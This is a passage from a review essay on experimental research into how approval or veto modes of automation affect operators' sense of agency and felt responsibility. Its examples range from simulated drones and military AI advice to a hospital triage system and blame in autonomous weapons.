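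Nobody in the simulation could be hurt, and participants rated their role in causing a manoeuvre that avoided a collision. People may claim credit for a rescue more readily than they accept blame for a death, so the ratings might differ after a wrong shot. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* studied agency with somewhat higher stakes by having participants order a person or a robot to give someone else real, mildly painful electric shocks.

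Thirteen people from one laboratory are also a narrow basis for conclusions about military crews. Each gave only one rating per setting. The purpose of the rating question was fairly obvious, so participants may have realised they were supposed to feel less involved when the computer did more.

### Does binding measure agency?

Under full automation, participants had no keypress to time, so they estimated the delay from the green light and sound. This delay was between two outside events, whereas at the other settings it was between the participant's own movement and an outside event. Movement can alter how people perceive time, whether or not they feel responsible for what follows.

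In the first experiment in *Intentional Binding* (Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, 2023), 40 people either pressed a key that turned a symbol yellow or watched a symbol appear and turn yellow by itself. They showed the usual binding effect, underestimating the delay before the color change by 149 milliseconds when they had pressed the key and by 79 when they had only watched.

A second group of 40 pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the symbols were already changing colour at random, so the keypress seemed to make no difference. Participants felt responsible for the colour change in only one condition, but their underestimates were almost the same in both (131 and 143 milliseconds). The results were about seven times more likely if binding did not differ between the conditions than if it differed by the amount usually reported.

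This is a serious problem for the binding result under full automation, but less so for approval, because participants pressed the same button at the other three settings. However, those settings may have demanded different amounts of attention, and Gutzeit and colleagues note that people may judge intervals to be shorter when a task demands more of it. Someone who has just worked out and entered a heading may be concentrating harder than someone who has only pressed a button, and could give a shorter estimate for that reason alone.

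Other experiments question whether binding has anything to do with intention. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) had participants press a key themselves or had an experimenter push their finger down. The 43 participants in the first experiment gave no shorter interval estimates for voluntary presses than for forced ones. Their estimates for both were shorter than for a tone followed by another tone, so binding did occur, but it did not depend on anyone intending to act.

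Studies still disagree about whether intentional binding depends on acting. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, found equal binding in virtual reality whether people pressed a button or watched a matching recorded press. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the study and found more binding when people acted. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, another virtual-reality experiment, found no binding at any of three delays and a reversed effect at the two longer ones.

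Because binding is in doubt as a measure of agency, the case that approval fails to preserve agency depends mostly on the ratings. Ratings can be biased, but the criticisms of time estimates don't apply to them.

The two measures can also give different results. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied people who commanded a computer to act, which then led to a further outcome. Participants showed binding for the computer's first action but not for the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused that outcome when it was meaningful and their command was specific. An operator might similarly feel little agency over an aircraft's destruction and yet conclude, on reflection, that they caused it. They may be less likely to conclude this if the "approve" button is the same for every target, since pressing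 it specifies very little.

### Assistance from robots

More recent work on robots has found a similar decline in agency, using ratings alone. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The computer blended the participant's direction with its own, using a weight *α* that ran from 0 (joystick only) to 1 (computer only):

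direction of movement = *α* × computer's direction + (1 − *α*) × participant's direction

Participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw" at five values of *α*. Their agency scores on all four statements fell as *α* rose, with most of the drop in the middle of the range. The arm took longer, less efficient paths on trials where participants felt more agency (*r* = 0.52), so some of the loss of agency came with better performance.

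The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, even when the computer chose the direction entirely. The default was therefore always the same: if the participant did nothing, the arm stayed still. As with the autopilot's approval setting, the sense of agency fell even though the default did not change.

Some kinds of assistance do not reduce the sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 30 people who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Without their knowledge, a computer reduced their errors by a set percentage. Ratings of control rose with 33% assistance, and did not fall significantly below those for unassisted control until assistance exceeded 90%. The task fixed where the cursor should go, and the computer only made participants' steering more accurate,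 whereas in the autopilot study it took over a choice that participants would otherwise have made. An air-defence display that smooths a shaky track may therefore reduce the operator's sense of agency less than one that picks the target.

An operator's sense of agency may also depend on who set up the automation. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their agency on a five-point scale. In their statistical model, agency was 0.87 points lower than under direct control when the robot was autonomous but taught by the user, and 1.88 points lower when the manufacturer had programmed it. A captain who writes a ship's firing rules might likewise feel more agency over an automatic shot than one who inherits them. This is only a suggestion, though, because the participants rated imagined robots and had little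 experience of real ones.

### Less agency and less risk

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three experiments in which automation made students less willing to gamble. If people who feel less agency also take less care, automation should have had the opposite effect. Participants inflated a balloon on a screen and earned a little money for each pump. They could stop at any time and keep the money, but if the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned from it.

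In the first experiment, 55 participants either pressed a key for every pump of a balloon or started the pumping and let the computer pump every 0.3 seconds until they stopped it. Among balloons that did not burst, they stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with automation. Pumping by hand resembles approval, since the balloon grows only when the person acts, while automated pumping resembles a veto, since the balloon grows until the person stops it or it bursts. The veto-like condition made people more cautious, though some may have stopped early to allow for their own reaction time.

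Taking more risk could raise a player's earnings in this game. If the balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 2nd to the 45th, stopping after 22 or 23 pumps would have earned the most on average. Stopping was always the safe choice in the game, but a weapon operator who stops a shot may save an airliner or let a missile through. A more cautious operator might therefore veto more shots or fewer, depending on which mistake they feared more.

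The second experiment also measured agency. The computer did the pumping at all four settings, and the 43 participants could always stop it, but their control over how it started varied. With high automation, the computer started by itself. With medium automation, it told participants which key to press and started anyway if they took more than two seconds. With low automation, they chose when to press the key, and with no automation, they chose both which key to press and when.

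| Automation | Agency rating (1 to 7) | Average pumps, unburst balloons |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.77 | 20.5 |
| Medium | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| Low | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| None | 5.12 | Not significantly different from any other setting |

The experiment gives good evidence that automation lowered participants' sense of agency, but weaker evidence that lower agency made them more cautious. Chen and Zhang conclude from a statistical analysis that agency fully explains the effect of automation on risk-taking, which seems too strong. Agency was highest with no automation, but risk-taking did not rise along with it. Participants also rated their agency after each balloon, so a long run that ended safely may have made them feel more in control.

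Chen and Zhang also describe earlier work by Zanatto and colleagues, who found that people's sense of agency fell when they could not choose *what* to do or *whether* to do it, but not when they could not choose *when*. Under both approval and veto, the machine chooses what to shoot and the operator can still decide whether it shoots. If the sense of agency depends on those two choices and not on timing, moving from approval to veto might reduce it only a little, provided the operator has time to use the veto.

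### Separating level from reliability

The third balloon experiment kept the level of automation constant and varied its reliability. The computer warned 51 participants that a balloon was roughly half full on 80%, 50% or 20% of trials, and they knew which rate applied. Participants rated their agency at 3.91 with the most reliable warnings and 3.46 with the least reliable, and stopped after 37.4 and 32.5 pumps respectively. Agency explained only about a fifth of reliability's effect on risk-taking. Much of the rest may be common sense, since someone who knows a balloon is half full can safely keep pumping for a while.

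A higher *level* of automation lowered agency and risk-taking, while higher *reliability* raised both. Chen and Zhang explain this by dividing agency into two links, one between intention and action and one between action and effect. Automation that decides whether, when or how to start weakens the first link, because the action no longer comes from the person's intention. Reliable warnings strengthen the second, because people can better predict what will happen if they continue or stop.

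Vantrepotte and colleagues had found *stronger* binding with a *less* reliable system. Chen and Zhang attribute the difference to the type of error. Their own system erred by failing to warn, whereas they describe the earlier one as giving false alarms, which make people work harder to catch its mistakes. The studies also used different measures, so the conflict could equally be another sign that binding and ratings do not measure the same thing.

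The distinction matters when comparing real weapons, because systems that work by veto may also be more reliable than those that need approval. Commanders are more likely to let a system fire without approval if they trust it. If Chen and Zhang are right, the higher level of automation would lower the operator's sense of agency, while the greater reliability would raise it. These effects could cancel out, so a survey of crews might find no difference between approval and veto even if the default had a real effect.

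## Felt responsibility among people supervising drones

The autopilot and balloon experiments measured how strongly people felt they had caused an event. In a few recent experiments with simulated drones, researchers asked people how responsible they felt when something went wrong. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) found that people who could only accept or refuse a machine's single proposal felt much less responsible for a crash than people who could choose from at least two actions. Military cadets and officers who received AI advice on whether to attack also felt less responsible for their decisions, though the drop was small. None of these experiments included a veto, so they are better evidence about approval than about vetoing.

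### Ten critical situations

Faas and colleagues analysed data from 274 adults on Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself, with readings such as altitude, battery level and distance to the nearest obstacle. Thirty seconds in, a sound signalled trouble, such as strong wind or trees ahead. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

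One group could select any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it supposedly classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine situations, only one action would save the drone, and the system always left that action available, so participants with only one option could save the drone every time by selecting it.

This made responsibility hard to measure, because people in the one-action group who always accepted would never have seen a crash. The researchers therefore made every action in the tenth situation lead to a crash, although some looked plausible. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

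### One action or several

The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers together. Its statistic, *H*, is larger when the groups' average ranks differ more. If the number of actions had no effect, *H* would exceed 11.3 about 1% of the time. Dividing *H* by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups.

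| Measure | *H* | Share of variation | One-action group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% | Lower |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% | Lower |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% | Lower |
| The AI system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% | Differed only from the six-action group |
| Accuracy in the first nine situations | 128.88 | 47% | Higher |
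| Decision time | 28.79 | 11% | Shorter |

Going from two actions to one made a large difference to felt responsibility, but the groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. With about 68 people in each group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. People with two actions could therefore have felt somewhat less responsible than people with six without the test detecting it.

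The accuracy result mostly reflects the study's design, since the one-action group had no wrong action to select. More surprisingly, removing two or four of the wrong actions did not significantly improve accuracy. Performance improved only when participants had no alternative left, so Faas and colleagues asked why anyone should require a human supervisor in such a system.

Participants with one action felt less responsible, but they did not clearly blame the machine more. According to the paper's abstract, judgements of the AI system and its developer did not change, although the results include the small difference for the AI system shown in the table. These findings fit poorly with Cummings's suggestion that people hand responsibility over to the machine. Participants may instead have thought that nobody could have prevented the crash.

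The groups also had different experiences before the tenth situation. People with one available action had probably saved the drone nine times in a row, while the others had often chosen wrongly and crashed it. After causing several crashes, people may have assumed that the last one was their fault too. Some of the difference in felt responsibility could therefore come from earlier crashes rather than the number of available actions.

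The rating may also measure causal rather than moral responsibility, since "I was responsible for the crash" can mean "I caused it". Participants answered separate questions about how much they were to blame and how much they deserved punishment. Those answers would be closer to Cummings's claim, but the paper does not report them.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other results from the same experiment. Participants who had only one action available felt less autonomous than the rest. After the first situation, they rated their autonomy 0.45 points below the six-action group, a difference that could be due to chance, but after the tenth the gap was 0.94 points. The one-action group also got faster, taking about 4.0 seconds to respond in the first situation and 2.9 in the ninth, when the other groups took about 3.5.

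The researchers asked about responsibility only once, at the end, so it is unclear whether responsibility also changed with practice. If it fell with practice, as autonomy did, a test of ten situations would understate the effect on an operator who approves a machine's proposals for months.

### Accepting one action compared with vetoing it

People in the one-action group, like operators with a veto, could only allow or block an action the machine had chosen. If being given a single machine-chosen action weakens felt responsibility, operators with a veto may feel less responsible than operators who choose the action themselves.

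But the drone carried out the AI system's action only if the participant selected it, and crashed if the participant did nothing. The one-action group was therefore working by approval, level 5 on the ten-level scale. Their lower ratings agree with the results for the autopilot's approval setting.

The experiment did not include a veto condition, in which the drone would have carried out the AI system's action after seven seconds unless the participant stopped it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a veto would lower felt responsibility further.

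In the first nine situations, refusing the only selectable action always crashed the drone, so a participant who understood the task had no reason to refuse, whereas an air-defence operator who refuses a shot may save an airliner. Because a careful operator might sensibly fire or hold fire, they may be more like the group with two actions, which felt about as responsible as the group with six. This applies equally to approval and veto, because both let the operator choose between the same two outcomes.

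How responsible operators feel may therefore depend on the threat as much as on the default. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was heading for their radar, so holding fire may have seemed as senseless as letting the drone crash. A crew watching a distant, doubtful track with friendly aircraft nearby has a real decision to make, even if the system will fire without their input.

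### Real choices and pseudo-choices

Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of 2,800 decisions. The paper's counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections, but its discussion gives 44. Faas and colleagues think rejection was rare because it was probably a "pseudo-choice" that could not resolve the situation. They also conclude that participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

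The idea of a pseudo-choice comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that people who supervise a machine are morally responsible for preventing harm if they have the power to affect what happens, know enough about the situation, and are in control of their own actions. People with only "pseudo-options" lack that power. They seem able to influence the system, but nothing they do makes a relevant difference, as with a broken stop button. Sterz and colleagues distinguish such options from real but unattractive ones, such as halting a production line for fun.

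By that definition, rejecting every action was a real option in the first nine situations, because it caused a crash that the participant could have prevented. The definition doesn't seem to require a change for the better, even when the supervisor's job is to prevent harm, since Sterz and colleagues also count halting a production line for fun as a real option.

The tenth situation fits the definition of a pseudo-choice much better. Every action led to a crash, so participants with six actions had no more power to save the drone than participants with one. Those with two or more actions still felt much more responsible than those with one, presumably because they believed a different action would have worked. This contradicts the conclusion that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, since an apparent choice was enough.

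Felt responsibility is therefore a poor test of whether a person has real control. A designer could raise it by adding options that change nothing, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do so. An operator whose veto window is too short to use might likewise feel responsible, and be held accountable, for a shot they had no chance of stopping.

Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a person has only a split second to override the machine and may not press the button in time. A ten-second veto is probably a real option by their definition. But an operator who cannot tell within ten seconds whether a track is a missile may still lack the knowledge that moral responsibility requires.

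Accountability can discourage people from intervening. Someone who must file a report after overriding a machine, and expects to have no good explanation, may let a bad output stand. An army that required a written justification for every veto, but none for the shots that operators let through, would give its operators a reason not to veto.

### Cadets deciding whether to attack

Adriana Salatino of Belgium's Royal Military Academy and her colleagues studied decisions closer to a weapon operator's than those involved in the delivery drone crash, which hurt nobody. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators on a battlefield and decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only some scenarios were moral dilemmas. The cadets completed one block of scenarios without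 AI support, one with an aggressive AI system, and one with a conservative AI system.

The AI systems' input influenced the cadets' decisions in the dilemmas. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when working with either system. Because this was true even with the conservative system, they were not just trying to share the blame for attacks.

The researchers also used an implicit measure of agency (intentional binding is one such measure). Agency on this measure was higher in the dilemmas, even though the cadets' ratings of responsibility fell when they had AI support. This is another reason to distinguish the sense of agency from felt responsibility.

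### Fifteen seconds or four

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, added time pressure to the task. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the rest. The 36 participants were cadets and officers at the academy. In the dilemmas, an attack would eliminate enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

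When there was AI support, participants saw its recommendation after reviewing the scenario but before making their final decision. After each decision, they saw an image of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). If they ran out of time, the next scenario began, so the system never attacked by default.

Felt responsibility averaged 75.2 without AI advice and 69.1 with it (*p* = 0.002). It averaged 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4 seconds (*p* = 0.01). Time pressure had the clearest effect in the dilemmas, where the average rating fell from 73.8 to 70.3.

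These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible for what they decided. But the effect of AI advice was fairly consistent. If the changes in people's ratings follow a bell curve, the reported statistics imply that about 72% of people would feel less responsible with the advice than without it.

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly right, 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60.3% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report that neither AI advice nor time pressure significantly changed how often participants attacked. People might therefore feel slightly less responsible without acting differently, which would weaken the link Cummings draws between felt responsibility and care.

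The attack rate is a crude measure of care, though, because it could stay the same if the advice persuaded some participants to attack and others to hold fire. Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may make people rely too much on automation, but they do not report how often participants followed the advice.

In *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar task, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, and some of the AI system's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants again felt less responsible when working with the AI system, especially under time pressure.

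Working with the AI system lowered participants' felt responsibility and led to more bad decisions. Under time pressure, felt responsibility fell further, but participants did not follow bad advice more often. The advice could have caused the two effects separately, with automation bias leading to the bad decisions and participants feeling less responsible because they had help.

Participants also seemed to reassess their responsibility when the AI system was wrong, presumably because an obvious error reminded them that the decision was theirs. Air-defence operators would often get no such reminder, because a friendly aircraft displayed with a missile symbol looks like any other threat.

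Time pressure also complicates comparisons between real weapons. Armed forces have most reason to use a veto when there is little time to decide. Crews with a veto might therefore report feeling less responsible than crews who approve each shot because they have less time, even if it makes no difference that the weapon fires unless they stop it.

### Take-over requests and full autonomy

In their Swedish master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested what happens when people lose the ability to intervene. They had 33 people supervise a simulated ground vehicle while a drone flew ahead and sent back images of the route. On one mission, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and prompted the participant either to let it continue or to take over. On the other, the vehicle made every decision and the participant could only watch.

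Participants rated their responsibility for the mission's outcome at 3.85 out of 7 on average with take-over requests and 2.94 with full autonomy (*p* < 0.001). The average under full autonomy was above the lowest possible rating, even though participants had no means of intervening. An operator with a veto has less to do than one who answers requests but more power than one who only watches, so their felt responsibility might fall between the two. The thesis did not test this, although one participant, who worked in drone development, suggested letting operators intervene whenever they liked.

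### Online participants, students and soldiers

The ratings in these experiments are not directly comparable, because Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility for a crash, Salatino and colleagues for a decision, and Andersson and Othman for the outcome of a mission. Soldiers may feel fully responsible for choosing to attack but less so for what happens next. That could help explain why the cadets and officers gave such high ratings even with AI advice.

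The online participants also probably knew little about flying drones or supervising machines. Faas and colleagues (2024) speculate that losing options might matter more to expert drone pilots than to expert supervisors, who may be used to intervening only occasionally. Air-defence operators are probably more like the supervisors, so the online results could overstate how much these operators would mind having only one action.

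Sense of agency also differs between soldiers and students, and among soldiers. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), participants could earn money by giving another person painful electric shocks. On some trials they chose freely whether to give a shock, and on others the experimenter told them what to do. By the intentional-binding measure, 39 civilian students had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The 38 junior cadets showed no such difference, apparently because their sense of agency was weaker than the students' even when they chose freely.

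In a second study, Caspar and colleagues found the difference among 30 senior cadets but not among 27 privates. If people respond to a machine's choices as they do to an officer's orders, taking choices away from privates might barely affect their sense of agency, which is already low. Results from cadets and officers may therefore not apply to an enlisted soldier at a console. However, the usual doubts about intentional binding apply, and a weak sense of agency need not mean little felt responsibility.

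Military participants may also differ from civilians in how well they judge a machine's advice. Defense One (2026) reported on a study in which cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken AI system. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, so this knowledge may matter more than being soldiers.

Experienced officers may make different decisions from cadets. Expert officers helped select the 15 moral dilemmas in *Split-Second Decisions* and chose to attack only 20% of the time, according to the paper's supplement. In the earlier time-pressure experiment, which also had 15 dilemmas per block, participants attacked in 60% of them. If the dilemmas were the same, the participants attacked three times as often as the experts. However, the experts were reviewing scenarios for a study and may have had more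 time to think.

Experiments with simulated harm can show whether changing an interface changes how responsible people say they feel, because participants in every condition know that nobody will be hurt. They give little idea of how large the effect would be after a real death. Participants in the time-pressure experiment faced 180 scenarios and rated their responsibility after each decision, whereas an operator might shoot down a friendly aircraft once in a career and think about it for years. A six-point drop could be trivial beside that much guilt, or the effect could be larger because the operator has more reason to look for an excuse.

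The participants also had no inquiry or court martial to fear, so the experiments cannot show how the prospect of real accountability would affect their ratings. Caspar and colleagues did use real pain, but the people who received the shocks were volunteers who took turns giving them.

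## Studies that compare approval with veto directly

A few studies changed the mode from approval to veto, whereas the experiments with autopilots and drones varied how much the machine did or how many choices it left people. Engineers ran most of these studies to find out how many unmanned vehicles one person can handle, and they measured performance and workload. One recent pair of experiments measured responsibility by asking onlookers, who held a nurse with a veto about as responsible as one who had to approve. No published experiment appears to have compared the two modes and asked operators how responsible they felt.

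### Controlling unmanned vehicles

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) studied how many simulated vehicles one operator could control while looking for targets. They varied the level of automation and the accuracy of the computer's advice. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) write in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that approval had clear performance advantages over both veto and manual control in that study.

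As in the example of 100 tracks, approval and veto can produce different results even if operators take the same care in both. The better-scoring mode depends partly on how heavily the score penalises each kind of error, so a performance score alone cannot show whether operators behaved differently.

*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013) reports no significant differences between approval and veto. Pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background operated a simulated unmanned aircraft by approval or by veto. The researchers measured how accurately they handled images, how fast they completed three kinds of task, their workload and their awareness of the situation. They also found no significant differences between the groups, and no sign that the mode mattered more to one group than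 another. The work began as Reynolds's (2009) master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*.

This result is compatible with Ruff's, because the mode would make little difference if Reynolds's participants had time to answer every proposal. It does not show that the modes are equivalent, since an experiment can easily miss a modest difference.

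### Thirty seconds to stop a strike

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested a veto over simulated weapons. Each of their 12 participants supervised four armed drones with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes, once at a moderate pace and once with more changes of plan. Nine were US Air Force officers or in officer training. Each participant used one level of automation, with three people per level.

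| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired | Strikes on cancelled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A table of times | Operator | Most |
| 2 | A colour-coded timeline | Operator | Joint fewest |
| 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | Operator | Joint fewest |
| 6 | The timeline, with a countdown before each action | Computer, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds | Second most |

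The researchers left out level 5, approval, because they thought it too similar to the levels they had included. The closest comparison of approval with veto is therefore between level 2 and level 6, the veto level, which had the same timeline. At level 2, a drone reported that it was ready, and the operator pressed a button to fire. This resembles approving a planned strike, although the computer did not propose the strike.

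Drones spent less time waiting when operators had a veto than at any other level, though the difference from level 2 fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.078). Some of this advantage comes from the design of the levels, because a drone at level 2 sits idle if the operator forgets to fire, while under a veto the computer fires unless the operator stops it. The overall performance score with a veto was significantly better only than the score at level 4, and only in the busier session.

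Operators scored poorly at level 4 mainly because the display drew their attention to clashes far ahead, and they kept asking to postpone deadlines while neglecting their other drones. The default had little to do with it. In the simulation, a request made *t* seconds ahead had a 1 − *e*^(−*t*/450) chance of being granted, which is only about 12% with a minute to go. The low scores surprised Mitchell and colleagues, who regarded level 4 as the closest match to the approval mode in Ruff's experiment. But the computer's suggestions at level 4 were about the timing of strikes, not whether to approve one, so the two studies do not really conflict.

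According to the report's summary, operators with a veto struck more targets by mistake, but operators at level 1 made the most of these errors. In each session, messages cancelled some of the targets, and an operator who missed a cancellation could destroy a target that should have been spared. Only eight such strikes occurred among all 12 participants, who had nominally five opportunities each. Seven of the eight were in the busier session, so operators with a veto can have made at most three there. If the level of automation had no effect, differences at least this large would appear by chance about 88% of the time.

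Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless offer an explanation close to Cummings's moral buffer. They suggest that operators with a veto were "reluctant to intervene in what they deemed was the automation's responsibility". This interpretation rests on a few errors, and the researchers did not report asking participants about responsibility. Operators at level 1 had no automation to leave the firing to, yet they made more errors.

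Other results also suggest that operators with a veto had not left the strikes to the computer. They correctly stopped an action 13 times, five times with the veto box and eight times by removing the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. They also had the best ratings for awareness of the current situation. However, their slow answers to routine questions suggest that they had little attention to spare.

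The experiment had only three people per level, so it was very unlikely to settle the question. A simple comparison of two groups of three has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three standard deviations, which is several times larger than most effects in psychology.

### Pilots who kept or gave up weapon release

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) put 12 experienced pilots in a flight simulator. They had to steer along a path, correct lights and gauges that strayed from normal, and deal with about one ground target a minute. In one six-minute trial, the computer found and identified each target and selected a weapon, but the pilot decided whether to release it. In another, the computer released the weapon as well. The pilots did everything by hand in three further trials.

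Pilots corrected the lights and gauges faster when they kept control of weapon release (3.28 seconds against 3.81), but steered more accurately when they gave it up. Both differences only just reached statistical significance. Hancock favours leaving release to the pilot, which makes sense if correcting a fault half a second sooner matters more than steering slightly more accurately. Hancock admits this trade-off is hard to judge outside a particular mission.

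In the fully automated trial, pilots could only watch and report afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Hancock describes no way for them to stop a release, so the trial did not test a veto. On the ten-level scale, the experiment compared level 5 with something like level 7 and skipped level 6, the veto level.

Hancock expected pilots to find full automation more taxing because they would be responsible for the weapon without being able to control it, but their workload ratings showed no difference. Perhaps the pilots did not feel responsible for what the computer fired at, or perhaps they did but found it no burden in a short simulation where the targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids. Asking them how responsible they felt would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but none of the studies of unmanned vehicles and weapon release appears to have included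 such a question.

### The nurse in, on and out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, gives the clearest comparison of responsibility under approval and under veto. It describes two online experiments based on a story in which a hospital AI system called Astra sorts incoming patients by urgency and misclassifies one, who dies a preventable death. Participants judged the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, and the hospital's IT staff and board.

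In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions and much less responsible in the third, a gap of more than 1.39 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of either of the first two versions would give a higher rating than a random reader of the third about 84% of the time.

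Responsibility ratings for the IT staff and the board also differed little between approval and veto, but changed by at least 0.73 standard deviations when the nurse was out of the loop. Presumably they rose as the nurse's fell. People assigned Astra the same amount of responsibility in every condition.

Omission bias would lead people to excuse a nurse who fails to override more readily than one who wrongly authorises. Jamison and colleagues found a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story. With about 87 people reading each version, the hospital experiment had roughly an 84% chance of detecting a gap that size. It found no such gap, though it could have missed a smaller one. This suggests that onlookers make less allowance for inaction when stopping errors is part of someone's job.

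The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the system satisfied two conditions for meaningful human control proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first is that the system responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and the second is that at least one person who understands the system is answerable for what it does. When the system failed these conditions, participants' judgements of the IT staff and the board changed, but their judgements of the nurse did not. They apparently blamed those higher up for the poorly controlled system without excusing the nurse who operated it.

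The abstract omits how long the nurse had to override a decision. Onlookers might judge a nurse with several minutes differently from an air-defence operator with ten seconds.

### Why blame does not reveal feelings

Onlookers judge after reading in a short story that the machine erred and that the death was preventable. An operator has seen the machine handle many cases, most of them correctly, and may remember having had no reason to doubt it in this one. Onlookers also have nothing to lose by blaming the nurse, whereas an operator may look for an excuse or dwell on a mistake that others would forgive.

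Onlookers and operators may interpret a question about responsibility differently. An onlooker who says the nurse was responsible may mean that checking was the nurse's job, which is equally true under approval and veto. An operator may instead think about whether the death felt like their own doing. Faas and colleagues found that people who could only accept or refuse one action felt much less responsible for a drone crash, but the researchers did not ask anyone else to judge how responsible those people were.

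This difference could easily leave an operator with a veto in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers. An operator with a veto may feel like a bystander to the machine's decision during the countdown, but investigators may later see them as the person who could have stopped it.

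This would worsen the problem Cummings describes. Blame can make operators more careful only if they expect it, and those who feel that the machine is responsible may not expect it. The opposite mismatch can also occur, when operators feel guilty about a shot that others forgive.

Research on other kinds of automation supports Elish's idea as far as blame is concerned. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers blame people more for a machine's mistake if those people could in theory have taken control. A veto gives an operator that option. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes a study of crashes involving partly automated cars, in which participants mostly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid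 the crash.

The driving study is the stronger evidence for a crumple zone, because Elish's term implies that the blame is misplaced. Blaming the nurse may be fair if the nurse had time to examine the patient but did not. Blaming someone is much harder to defend if you accept that they were poorly placed to prevent the accident.

### Do people excuse humans who work with autonomous weapons?

Some evidence seems to suggest the opposite. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous weapons. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, who read about a general sending an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs surrendering enemy soldiers. The pilot is an experienced human in one version and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions"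 in the other.

Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility 0.89 standard deviations lower than the human pilot's, but still above the midpoint of the scale. They rated the general's responsibility 0.65 standard deviations higher when the pilot was an AI system. The average of the general's and the pilot's responsibility did not differ significantly between the two versions.

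People blamed the general who used an autonomous weapon more than a general who sent a human, but less than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen are right that people blamed the general less than the pilot. But they also write that people tend to excuse commanders more when they work with a machine than with another human, and their ratings show the opposite.

This fits a weak version of the crumple zone. Some of the responsibility a human pilot would have carried passed to the nearest remaining human, and some stayed with the machine. However, the general was not supervising the strike and had no chance to approve or veto it. The AI pilot also committed a deliberate war crime, whereas the Patriot and Aegis operators faced honest mistakes in identification. People may be more willing to blame a machine for a deliberate wrong than for misreading a radar track.

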